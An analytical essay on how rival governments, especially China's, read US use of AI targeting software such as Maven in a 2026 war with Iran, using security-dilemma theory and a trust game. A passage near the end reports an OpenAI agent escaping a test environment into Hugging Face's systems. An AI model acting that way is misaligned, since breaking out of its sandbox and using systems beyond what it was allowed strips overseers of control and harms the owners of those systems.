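# How rival states read battlefield AI use, and whether signals of restraint change their minds

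## AI in the 2026 Iran war and what an outside observer could see

Battlefield AI use means using artificial intelligence in combat operations, from sorting intelligence to proposing targets and guiding weapons. Several militaries had done this for years before 2026, when the United States relied on it throughout a large air campaign against Iran. US officials publicly praised the software during the campaign. Other governments, particularly China's, then had to judge whether they had seen a method to copy, a threat to deter, or evidence that the United States means them harm.

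That judgement concerns capability, which is what a state can do, and intent, which is what it plans or wants to do. A signal is an act or statement a state uses to try to change what others believe about either one, though observers also draw conclusions from things not meant as signals, such as a line in a budget. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. If the second state builds up in response and the first responds in turn, the two are in an arms race, which differs from two states modernizing in parallel for domestic reasons. Track-two dialogue means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who can explore a subject without committing their governments.

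Most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from published statements, some by officials asking Congress for money and some by the company that sells the software. These statements are good evidence of what the speakers wanted others to know, but much weaker evidence of what they privately believe.

### The course of the war

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the same time. *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026), from US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, puts the first strikes at 1:15 a.m. Eastern time. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases and allies in the Gulf, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz.

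The intense American bombing lasted 38 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but the truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough around the start of November, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, less intensely than in the spring, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. Nearly all the public information about AI in the war concerns the first 38 days.

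### From raw intelligence to a strike

The US military's main software was the Maven Smart System, built by the technology company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Maven is a decision-support system, which means that it combines and analyses data and recommends options, such as targets, while a person formally decides. No public account describes it selecting and attacking targets by itself, as an autonomous weapon does.

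The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. The kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, runs roughly as follows.

1. Data arrive from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted communications and documents, and Maven lays them over a single map. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 separate sources.
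2. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Analysts review and validate the labels.
3. A language model, a program that reads and writes text, lets analysts question the material in plain English. It can also look for patterns across thousands of earlier detections and help to develop courses of action.
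4. The user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. Someone with the authority approves the strike, and the order can go out from the same screen.
6. Sensors watch the result. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

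Much of the gain comes from joining these steps together. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The best public measure of the effect comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well in them as a cell with more than 2,000 staff did in the 2003 Iraq war. Exercises are easier than war, and nobody has published an equivalent measurement from Iran.

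Claude, the language model in Maven, is made by Anthropic, which was by then in open dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. Claude's share of the work is less clear. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as listing "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder, an AI news site, summarised both reports. All of these accounts come from the press and rely mostly on unnamed sources.

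Specialists who know the software made more modest claims. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2026), recorded in the first days of the war, Emmy Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that some of what Maven does is simply moving data around, without AI. She thought language models were very good at dull tasks such as writing the daily report to headquarters, but said she did not know exactly what CENTCOM was doing with them.

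In a lawsuit over pollution from a data centre, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, swore that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had supported the strikes. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* gives the filing's figures as more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Ynet's *Pentagon used Musk's Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran* calls this the first explicit acknowledgement by a senior US official that the military used a chatbot in the strikes. Yet CSIS describes Anthropic as the only supplier of Maven's language models, and it quotes a Pentagon undersecretary who complained of dependence on one AI vendor. Grok may have run outside Maven. Stanley also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, since he was arguing that the data centre had to keep running.

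### What people decided

Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reported. Jack Shanahan, a former senior Air Force officer who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, explained the procedure at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Software may help find a target. Staff then nominate it, and a human commander, usually a three-star officer, decides whether to hit it. The most sensitive cases can go up to the defense secretary or the White House.

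Staff nominate and vet deliberate targets in advance. Dynamic targets appear during the fighting, and Shanahan said the whole process for them can take less than ten minutes. He agreed with the moderator that AI probably matters more in dynamic targeting. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The governing directive, 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires senior reviews before anyone designs or fields a weapon that picks its own targets.

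The value of human review depends on how much time and information the reviewer has. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the same panel that a thousand strikes in a day leaves about seventy seconds for each (the correct figure is 86) if they are handled one after another. Targets could get more time than that, because teams can work in parallel and staff had probably vetted many first-day targets long before. The risk may be greater later in a campaign. After about two weeks, Shanahan said, commanders have worked through the list of planned targets and start asking for more, and reviewers under that pressure may begin to rubber-stamp what the software offers.

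### How many strikes, and how many with AI

The official counts are fairly consistent. On 2 March the Pentagon said US forces had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (New Kerala, *US Reveals Epic Fury*). Three days later the total had passed 2,000 (Bloomberg, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, lists more than 13,000. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, repeated that figure on 8 April and added that more than 4,000 were dynamic targets (LatestLY). The 13,000 total averages about 340 targets a day over 38 days.

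All of these figures count targets struck, not strikes in which AI played a part, although people often cite them that way. Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" US forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reports that he said at a trade event that the operation "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. By the time of the CFR panel, Feldstein was referring to over 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance", and a July essay, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), said Maven had supported almost all of 13,500 strikes.

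"Enabled" could mean that a model found the target or that an officer looked at it on Maven's map. The Pentagon may be unable to separate the two. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq, a US military spokesperson replied that they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in a campaign that relied heavily on Maven, but nobody has published how many of those targets AI found or chose.

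Other numbers have also become exaggerated in later coverage. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets while US forces struck about 1,000. According to a later article in The Decoder, Claude's system suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. A foreign analyst who relied on the press would overestimate what the model did.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 killed, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

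The building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's regime. By 2016 a wall separated it from the compound, Air Force Times reported, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. An American analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder.

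More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. CENTCOM declined to comment while its inquiry was open. CENTCOM received the investigators' findings in April, according to the CNN report, but AP (2026) found in July that the administration had neither released them nor directly accepted blame. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

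Unnamed officials have given two accounts of what caused the school strike. The first is human error. The New York Times reported in March that officials thought new technology an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources to the same effect. Shanahan, who said he had few facts, similarly guessed that nobody had corrected an old entry in the target database. The second account comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one contributing failure, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in a newsletter post whose headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates what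 Bloomberg found.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. A stale record is a human failure, but software that reads the record can still recommend the site, and a hurried reviewer who trusts the software can still approve it. How much weight the recommendation carried and whether a slower process would have caught the error remain in dispute. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), takes the middle position that the error was human and that AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in tracking the target, modelling it or matching a weapon to it.

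### Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela

AI targeting predates the Iran war, which Feldstein singles out for the scale and openness of its AI use. He told the CFR panel that Israel had used a system called Gospel in Gaza to nominate buildings as targets, and another called Lavender to nominate suspected members of militant groups. Press investigations described very short human reviews and an error rate of about 10 percent. Feldstein knew of no corresponding figure for Iran, and the Gaza figure is not a valid substitute, because picking suspected militants out of a civilian population is a different task from locating a radar station.

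In the war in Ukraine, drones have recently begun to carry AI that guides them and lets one operator control perhaps five to ten at once. The CFR panellists had not seen this in the Iran war. Iran's drones were mostly preprogrammed, while the Americans used AI throughout the kill chain.

The Venezuelan case was far smaller. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in a January 2026 raid and, according to press reports, used Claude through an unidentified Palantir system. The public evidence does not show what the model contributed. Foreign governments could still see from the raid and the Iran war that the United States had used the same commercial model in two operations within two months.

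### What a foreign government could and could not observe

Without any spies, a foreign ministry could have assembled a good deal.

- It could follow the tempo of the campaign through fact sheets and briefings: over 1,000 targets on the first day, and 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, a CSIS estimate that appears in an AFP article carried by Al-Monitor (2026).
- Officials boasted freely. Stanley told Congress that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", and called Maven the best AI-enabled command system on the planet. The Pentagon even released usage figures, including a peak of about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models process). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead", in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).
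- Budgets and contracts showed that the commitment would outlast the war. A March memo made Maven a program of record, meaning a formally approved acquisition programme, and the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal 2027.
- Leaks, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, court filings and Palantir's own demonstration videos supplied details of how the software works.

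Tempo is the most striking of these and the easiest to misread. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute pointed out on ChinaTalk that Iran's air defences were largely out of action within days, which let aircraft carry out many more strikes. The exercise results suggest that software removed a bottleneck in staff work, but a rival could not tell from the daily totals how much of the pace came from Maven and how much from the loss of Iran's air defences. Against a country with working air defences, the same software might lead to far fewer strikes.

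Public sources did not show how well the AI performed. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced in Iran, and both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss the system's wartime performance with AFP. Feldstein did not know the error rate and thought that either it was classified or nobody had worked it out. Shanahan was not convinced that anyone had independently evaluated the newest language models before their use in combat. RUSI judged that the degree of human oversight "remains unclear". Foreign intelligence services may know more. Satellites and radars can record when and where weapons land, but a service would need a source inside the headquarters or access to its logs to learn how long an officer studied a recommendation before approving it.

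The rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, were also secret, so outsiders had to infer them from what leaders said and did. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had dismantled its programme for reducing civilian casualties before the war. Soon after the fighting began, Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement" (Michigan Public, 2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that by September CENTCOM had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. A suspicious government could take the first two facts as proof of recklessness and the third as damage control, while a less suspicious one could see a military correcting a mistake. Neither government has the text of the rules, which would help to decide between these readings.

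## The view that fast wartime adoption looks like hostile intent and drives a race

The most pessimistic reading of the Iran campaign is that American use of AI made other states more afraid of the United States and so more likely to arm against it. On this view, a rival that sees the United States using AI widely in a war takes this as a sign of hostile intent, trusts Washington less, and builds more military AI than it otherwise would have. Washington then notices the build-up and reacts in the same way, even if neither government wants a conflict.

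There is good evidence that rivals saw the American use of AI. The claim that they inferred hostile intent from it is much harder to defend, and most of the argument depends on that claim.

### The spiral and deterrence models

The classic account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), which uses the navies before the First World War as an example. Britain wanted a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain,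 but the British often overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade were to them in any quarrel.

Ten years later, Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, described two opposite ways of misjudging an adversary. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats to prevent war, and its threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and conciliation encourages that state.

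Jervis argued that supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about a particular state's intentions. Someone who thinks China mainly wants security will expect American displays of military AI to frighten it into building more, while someone who thinks it is waiting for a chance to take Taiwan will expect the same displays to deter it. Evidence about AI alone cannot settle which of them is right.

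### What rivals notice

The Pentagon's boasts about Maven were hard to miss, and Jervis gives a reason to expect such news to get more attention than any restraint. He argues that people overestimate hostility partly because they pay attention to dramatic events, such as the deployment of new weapons. Cooperative acts are often so undramatic that they hardly seem like events. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression on American statesmen. More recently, *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, reports that after the 2022 crisis over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, US leaders noted that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint.

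China's government noticed the American military's use of AI. On 11 March, in the second week of the war, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that China opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance" (TRT World, 2026). But Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) shows that he was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted use of their AI. His answer is therefore only weak evidence of how Beijing interpreted the strikes on Iran, and even weaker evidence of what its leaders said in private.

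Because press reports tended to exaggerate how much of the work the software did, a rival could also react to a more capable system than the United States had.

### From use to motive

Jervis offers several reasons why a government might treat a rival's new weapon as evidence of the rival's aims. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than the situation it faced. Peaceful governments also tend to assume that everyone knows they are peaceful, so they cannot see why their precautions would alarm anyone. In 1950, as American troops approached the Yalu River, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was sure that China would not intervene in Korea because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders decided that the only explanation was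 its unremitting hostility.

A similar exchange could easily happen over Maven. Pentagon officials who regard the software as overdue modernization may not see why it would worry anyone in Beijing, and may then take a Chinese build-up as proof of ambition. Jervis concluded from historical cases that states are, on balance, more likely to overestimate hostility than to underestimate it. But he warned that scholars study conflicts more often than peaceful relationships, so they know little about how accurately friendly states see each other.

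*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials, to examine how three governments judged an adversary's long-term intentions: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union in the late 1970s, and the second Reagan administration facing Mikhail Gorbachev. Yarhi-Milo proposed that observers attend selectively, with leaders relying on whatever they personally find vivid and credible, and intelligence services on what they are best at measuring. Two other possibilities were that observers relied on the adversary's military strength, or on costly behaviour such as invading a country or signing an arms treaty.

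The records mostly showed, as she had argued, that intelligence services inferred intentions from military capabilities. In the late 1970s, for instance, the American agencies that thought Soviet forces were strongest also expected the most aggressive Soviet foreign policy. Some of this reasoning was circular, since analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then inferred intentions from those estimates.

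Political leaders behaved differently. Jimmy Carter, his national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and his secretary of state Cyrus Vance hardly ever mentioned the Soviet build-up when they explained what they thought Moscow wanted. Brzezinski was the most hawkish of the three, yet in one report to Carter on Soviet weapons programmes he admitted that "we do not know why the Soviets are doing this". The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind. He had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev six months earlier, believed they had reached an understanding, and felt personally betrayed. Vance saw the invasion as an aberration and still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic.

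These findings support only part of the spiral argument about AI. They suggest that Chinese military intelligence would study Maven closely and might well treat it as a sign of American aims. They also suggest that China's top leaders would give more weight to the decision to attack Iran and kill its supreme leader, and to their own meetings with American leaders, than to the software the Americans used. If Xi Jinping came to see the United States as more dangerous in the spring of 2026, the war is a more likely cause than Maven.

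This is an extrapolation, because Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies judging non-democratic adversaries, and nobody has comparable evidence about Chinese leaders. She explains that the available records from non-democracies are too thin for a similar study.

Psychological experiments offer a little evidence. Abbe reviews research in which American participants tend to explain an ambiguous act by the actor's character, while East Asian participants consider more causes, including the circumstances. If this carries over to governments, a Chinese analyst should be quicker than an American one to think that the United States used AI because it was at war and had the software available. But other findings in the same review suggest the opposite. Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China. And in experiments by Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues, Chinese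 participants who felt a strong need to reach a quick conclusion relied more on the character of groups as an explanation. A foreign state is a group, and fatigue and time pressure, both common in a crisis, increase that need.

Abbe also finds that trying to see things from the adversary's side can make matters worse when each side already feels threatened. These average tendencies were found mostly among ordinary volunteers, and it is uncertain how well they describe a general staff or the Politburo.

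### How much trust restraint requires

A small game shows how a change in trust could lead to a build-up. Two states each choose whether to hold back on military AI or race. The observing state values the outcomes as follows.

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Observer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Observer races | 3 | 2 |

For each state, the best outcome is for both to hold back, and the worst is to hold back alone. Jervis called this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none leaves to chase a rabbit.

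The observer does not know what kind of state it faces. A defensive state will hold back if it expects the same in return, while an aggressive state will race whatever happens. Let trust, *t*, be the probability the observer gives to the other state being defensive. The observer's expected payoff is 4*t* if it holds back and 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 + *t* if it races. Holding back is at least as good when 4*t* ≥ 2 + *t*, so trust has to be at least 2/3.

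*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, analyses a general version of this game. Both states race if mistrust exceeds a ceiling, which the paper's formula puts at 1/3 for the payoffs above. Restraint therefore needs trust of at least 2/3. Even then it is not guaranteed, because two defensive states may still race if each expects the other to.

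Suppose the observer starts with a trust of 0.70 and then watches the other state use AI throughout a war. How far its trust should fall depends on how likely each kind of state was to do that. Say an aggressive state would have used AI with probability 0.9 and a defensive one with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, trust becomes

(0.70 × 0.8) / (0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.9) = 0.56 / 0.83 ≈ 0.675.

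This is still just above 2/3, so the observer still holds back. If the observer instead thinks a defensive state would have used AI with probability only 0.3, the same formula gives 0.21 / 0.48, or about 0.44, and the observer races. The table adds two cases, again with a starting trust of 0.70 and a probability of 0.9 for the aggressive state.

| Chance that a defensive state would use AI in war | Trust after seeing the use | Does holding back still pay? |
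|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.675 | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | No |

All the numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on the observer's belief about what a defensive state would have done. The break-even value for that belief is about 0.77.

The result also depends on how much trust the observer starts with. The example begins close to the threshold, so a small loss of trust is enough to start the observer racing. An observer who began with a trust of 0.90 would end at 0.75 even on the suspicious assumption of 0.3, and would continue to hold back. Nobody knows how much Chinese leaders trusted the United States in February 2026. If their trust was already below 2/3, the Iran war could not have caused them to start racing, because they would have been racing already.

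Weak evidence can also add up, but the Venezuelan raid and the Iran war should not be treated as independent evidence. The same government was using the same model both times, so an observer could learn much less from the second case than from the first. An observer who wrongly treated them as independent, at 0.8 against 0.9 each time, would go from 0.70 to 0.675 and then to 0.65, which is below the threshold.

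### Would any state at war have used the tool?

The main objection to the spiral argument is that almost any military with such software would use it once fighting began. Ukraine, defending its own territory, uses AI to guide drones. Commanders with thousands of possible targets want to save staff time whatever the war is for, and a country fighting for survival has at least as much reason to do so as an aggressor. A probability close to 0.8 or 0.9 that a defensive state would use AI in war therefore seems far more reasonable than 0.3. If defensive and aggressive states are equally likely to use it, a rival learns nothing about motive from its use, and trust should stay at 0.70.

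An observer who insists on 0.3 may be confusing what the attack on Iran shows with what the use of AI adds, given that a war was under way. The observer might reasonably think that a defensive state would rarely start such a war, and lower its trust because of the attack. But lowering trust again because of the AI would mostly count the same evidence twice.

A defender of the spiral view can reply that the United States used AI at great speed, boasted about it, and quarrelled in public with a supplier that wanted limits. These details might distinguish aggressive states from defensive ones better than the use of AI alone. The reply has some merit, but the details seem to me better evidence of how much risk the Pentagon will accept than of any plan against China.

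According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January, seven weeks before the war. It declared that speed wins and that moving too slowly had become a greater risk than moving imperfectly. Anyone in Beijing who had read it knew before the war that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI fast, and the war confirmed it.

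The spiral view does not depend on psychological bias. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modelled an arms race between states unsure of each other's aims and found that a build-up can rationally provoke fear. This requires that an aggressive state be more likely to build up than one that only wants security. That is often plausible in peacetime, when a security-seeking state can sometimes choose not to build, but in the middle of a war few governments would forgo a working tool to reassure a third country.

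A biased observer could still settle on 0.3. Yarhi-Milo's records include people on both sides whose views barely changed whatever the evidence. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, kept seeing the Soviet Union as expansionist despite all of Gorbachev's concessions. Chinese officials with equally fixed views would read hostility into the Iran campaign, but they would have read it into almost anything, so it would be odd to blame AI for their conclusion.

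### When both sides want an advantage

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (June 2026), Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, writes that when one side deploys new military AI, the other often feels pressure and devotes equal or greater resources to catching up. Without mutual trust or good channels of communication, both fear falling behind. He accepts that senior American officers have tried to signal restraint and that China has repeatedly said it does not want an AI arms race. But he thinks neither side is willing to look weak, and that the two could "win the race but lose security".

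So far this is the familiar security dilemma. Qi argues that the situation is worse, because both countries hope to use the new technology to change the status quo in their own favour rather than merely preserve it.

If the payoff for racing alone in the game rises from 3 to 5 and every other payoff stays the same, the observer prefers a lead to mutual restraint. Racing is then worth 5*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + 3*t*, while holding back is still worth 4*t*. Holding back would be at least as good as racing only if trust, *t*, were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even an observer certain that the other state was defensive would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4.

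The change is gradual. If racing alone is worth 3.5, the observer needs a trust of 0.8, and at 4 it needs complete certainty. Above 4, no amount of trust is enough, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If Qi is right about what the two countries want, suspicion is not the cause of the race, and much of it is justified. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treat spirals that come from real competition for security separately. Reassurance can help a lot when two states misjudge each other, but it does nothing when each would prefer a lead. In that case only a change in the payoffs would help, such as making a lead less valuable or harder to get.

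Battlefield use could still intensify the race in this version of the game. If the Iran campaign convinced Chinese planners that military AI works better than they had thought, they would put a higher value on a lead. They might then race harder even if their view of American intentions had not changed.

Qi asserts that both countries seek advantage but offers little evidence about how much either would risk for it. A government can want an edge and still prefer mutual restraint to one that makes war more likely. Qi himself assumes that the two sides share at least some interests when he recommends hotlines and a channel for checking whether an AI-related anomaly is real. He writes about deployments in general and does not discuss the Iran war.

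The result also depends on the game being played only once. Jervis pointed out that cooperation becomes possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players expect to meet indefinitely. Suppose each state will hold back as long as the other does, and will race for good after any breach. With the payoffs above, racing gains a state 1 in the first round and loses it 2 in every later round, so holding back is rational for any state that values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But each state must be able to see whether the other has held back, and software is much harder to count than ships.

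### Failures that look like attacks

AI malfunctions pose a more specific danger. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao warns that the other side could easily mistake an AI system's erroneous alert, misclassified object or unintended cyber operation for a deliberate hostile act. With little time and information, a government might retaliate before it had worked out that the cause was a technical fault.

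This argument differs from the one about wartime adoption because the rival misreads a single event in a crisis. Low trust makes that misreading more likely. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao describes suspicion, fear and uncertainty about intentions as long-standing features of US-China relations, so people in either country would probably be inclined to assume the worst after an accident.

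Acemoglu and Wolitzky include this kind of error in their model. An aggressive state always looks hostile, and a defensive one looks hostile only when the observer misperceives it. Suppose an observer's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the other state being defensive, is 0.70, and it believes a defensive state would look hostile by mistake 10 percent of the time. After one hostile-looking incident, trust falls to 0.07 / 0.37, or about 0.19. If the observer believes such mistakes happen half the time, trust falls only to about 0.54. An observer who knows that AI systems often fail therefore has less reason to treat one incident as an attack, which is a reason to tell rivals something about failure rates, even if they are embarrassing.

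A government that thought it was under attack might have only minutes to tell a fault from an attack, yet months after the strike on the school at Minab, officials still gave conflicting accounts of the part AI had played. Xiao also mentions the summer's incident in which an OpenAI agent got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The victim was a company, and a Chinese open-source model helped to contain the agent. If the agent had ended up in a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Xiao gives no case in which a government has mistaken an AI failure for an attack, so this part of the argument is still a prediction.

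### From lower trust to a larger build-up

Lower trust leads to a build-up only if falling behind would seriously harm a state. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side arms, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. States that can survive being cheated for a while can wait and see instead of acting at the first ambiguous sign of danger.

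In the example, holding back alone has a payoff of 0, which may be too low for two very large countries with nuclear weapons. If the payoff is 1, the trust needed for restraint drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If it is 1.5, the trust needed drops to 1/3, so the observer keeps holding back even after the suspicious reading lowers its trust to 0.44.

Qi gives a reason to think that falling behind in military AI could be very dangerous. Better AI for reconnaissance and strikes might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side would then doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and might feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to build military AI regardless of what they think of American motives. The Iran campaign is poor evidence for Qi's argument, since Iran had no nuclear weapons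 to hide and lost most of its air defences within days.

Planners may also never seriously consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the option of neither building. The American official Richard Perle similarly argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, it would only have wasted some money. This argument leaves out how the build-up would affect the Soviets, which is what the spiral model is about.

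Kydd concluded from his formal work that spirals between two states that mainly want security are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that his result comes from a game played once. In their repeated version, two defensive states eventually learn to trust each other if each can tell when the other has misread it. Otherwise, a few early mistakes may leave them stuck in permanent conflict, even when mistakes are rare. The players in their model care only about the current round, which makes them more short-sighted than most governments. Still, the pessimistic version resembles the present case in one important way. American officials do not know how Chinese leaders read the Iran campaign, so they cannot tell whether a later Chinese build-up is a reaction to it.

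A Chinese build-up in military AI would not by itself show that the Iran campaign caused it. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s in what looked like a spiral. Jervis argued that each step mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States was determined to prevent it. Xi had also been pressing the Chinese military to adopt AI faster well before the Iran war, with 2035 as the date for basic modernization. If Chinese spending on military AI simply keeps to that schedule, the Iran campaign did not cause it.

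## The views that rivals learn methods or are deterred

According to the learning view, militaries study foreign wars for technique, and a rival as wary as China made up its mind about American hostility long ago. If China was already modernizing to a timetable, the Iran war may have changed how its officers plan to fight more than what they think of the United States. According to the deterrence view, which Pentagon leaders favour in public, China saw a stronger opponent than it expected and will now be slower to challenge it. People who hold either view doubt the spiral view's central claim that the use of AI made the United States look more aggressive.

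### Ideas the PLA already had

Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer who studies the Chinese military at the research firm BluePath Labs, surveyed what Chinese military researchers published about the Iran war. In *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (Breaking Defense, August 2026), he argues that the war reinforced concepts that already guided the modernization of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). One is intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. Another is the kill web, which links many sensors and weapons so that the rest keep working if one is lost.

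Before the war, researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had described a system that would combine drone video, intercepted signals, satellite images and open-source information, then generate plans and pass targets to weapons. This is roughly what Maven does. Chinese officers already had the idea but needed evidence that it works, because the PLA has not fought a major war in nearly five decades.

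Learning also goes beyond copying. Graham points out that Chinese analysts can learn from a failed strike, which exposes the limits of a sensor, or from the number of interceptors a defender uses up. An officer who studies the war might come to want a Chinese Maven, cheap drones to exhaust American air defences, and better-protected command posts. None of those conclusions depends on why the United States attacked Iran.

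In the trust game, the learning view requires only that either defensive states at war use AI about as readily as aggressive ones, or Chinese trust was already too low for restraint to make a difference.

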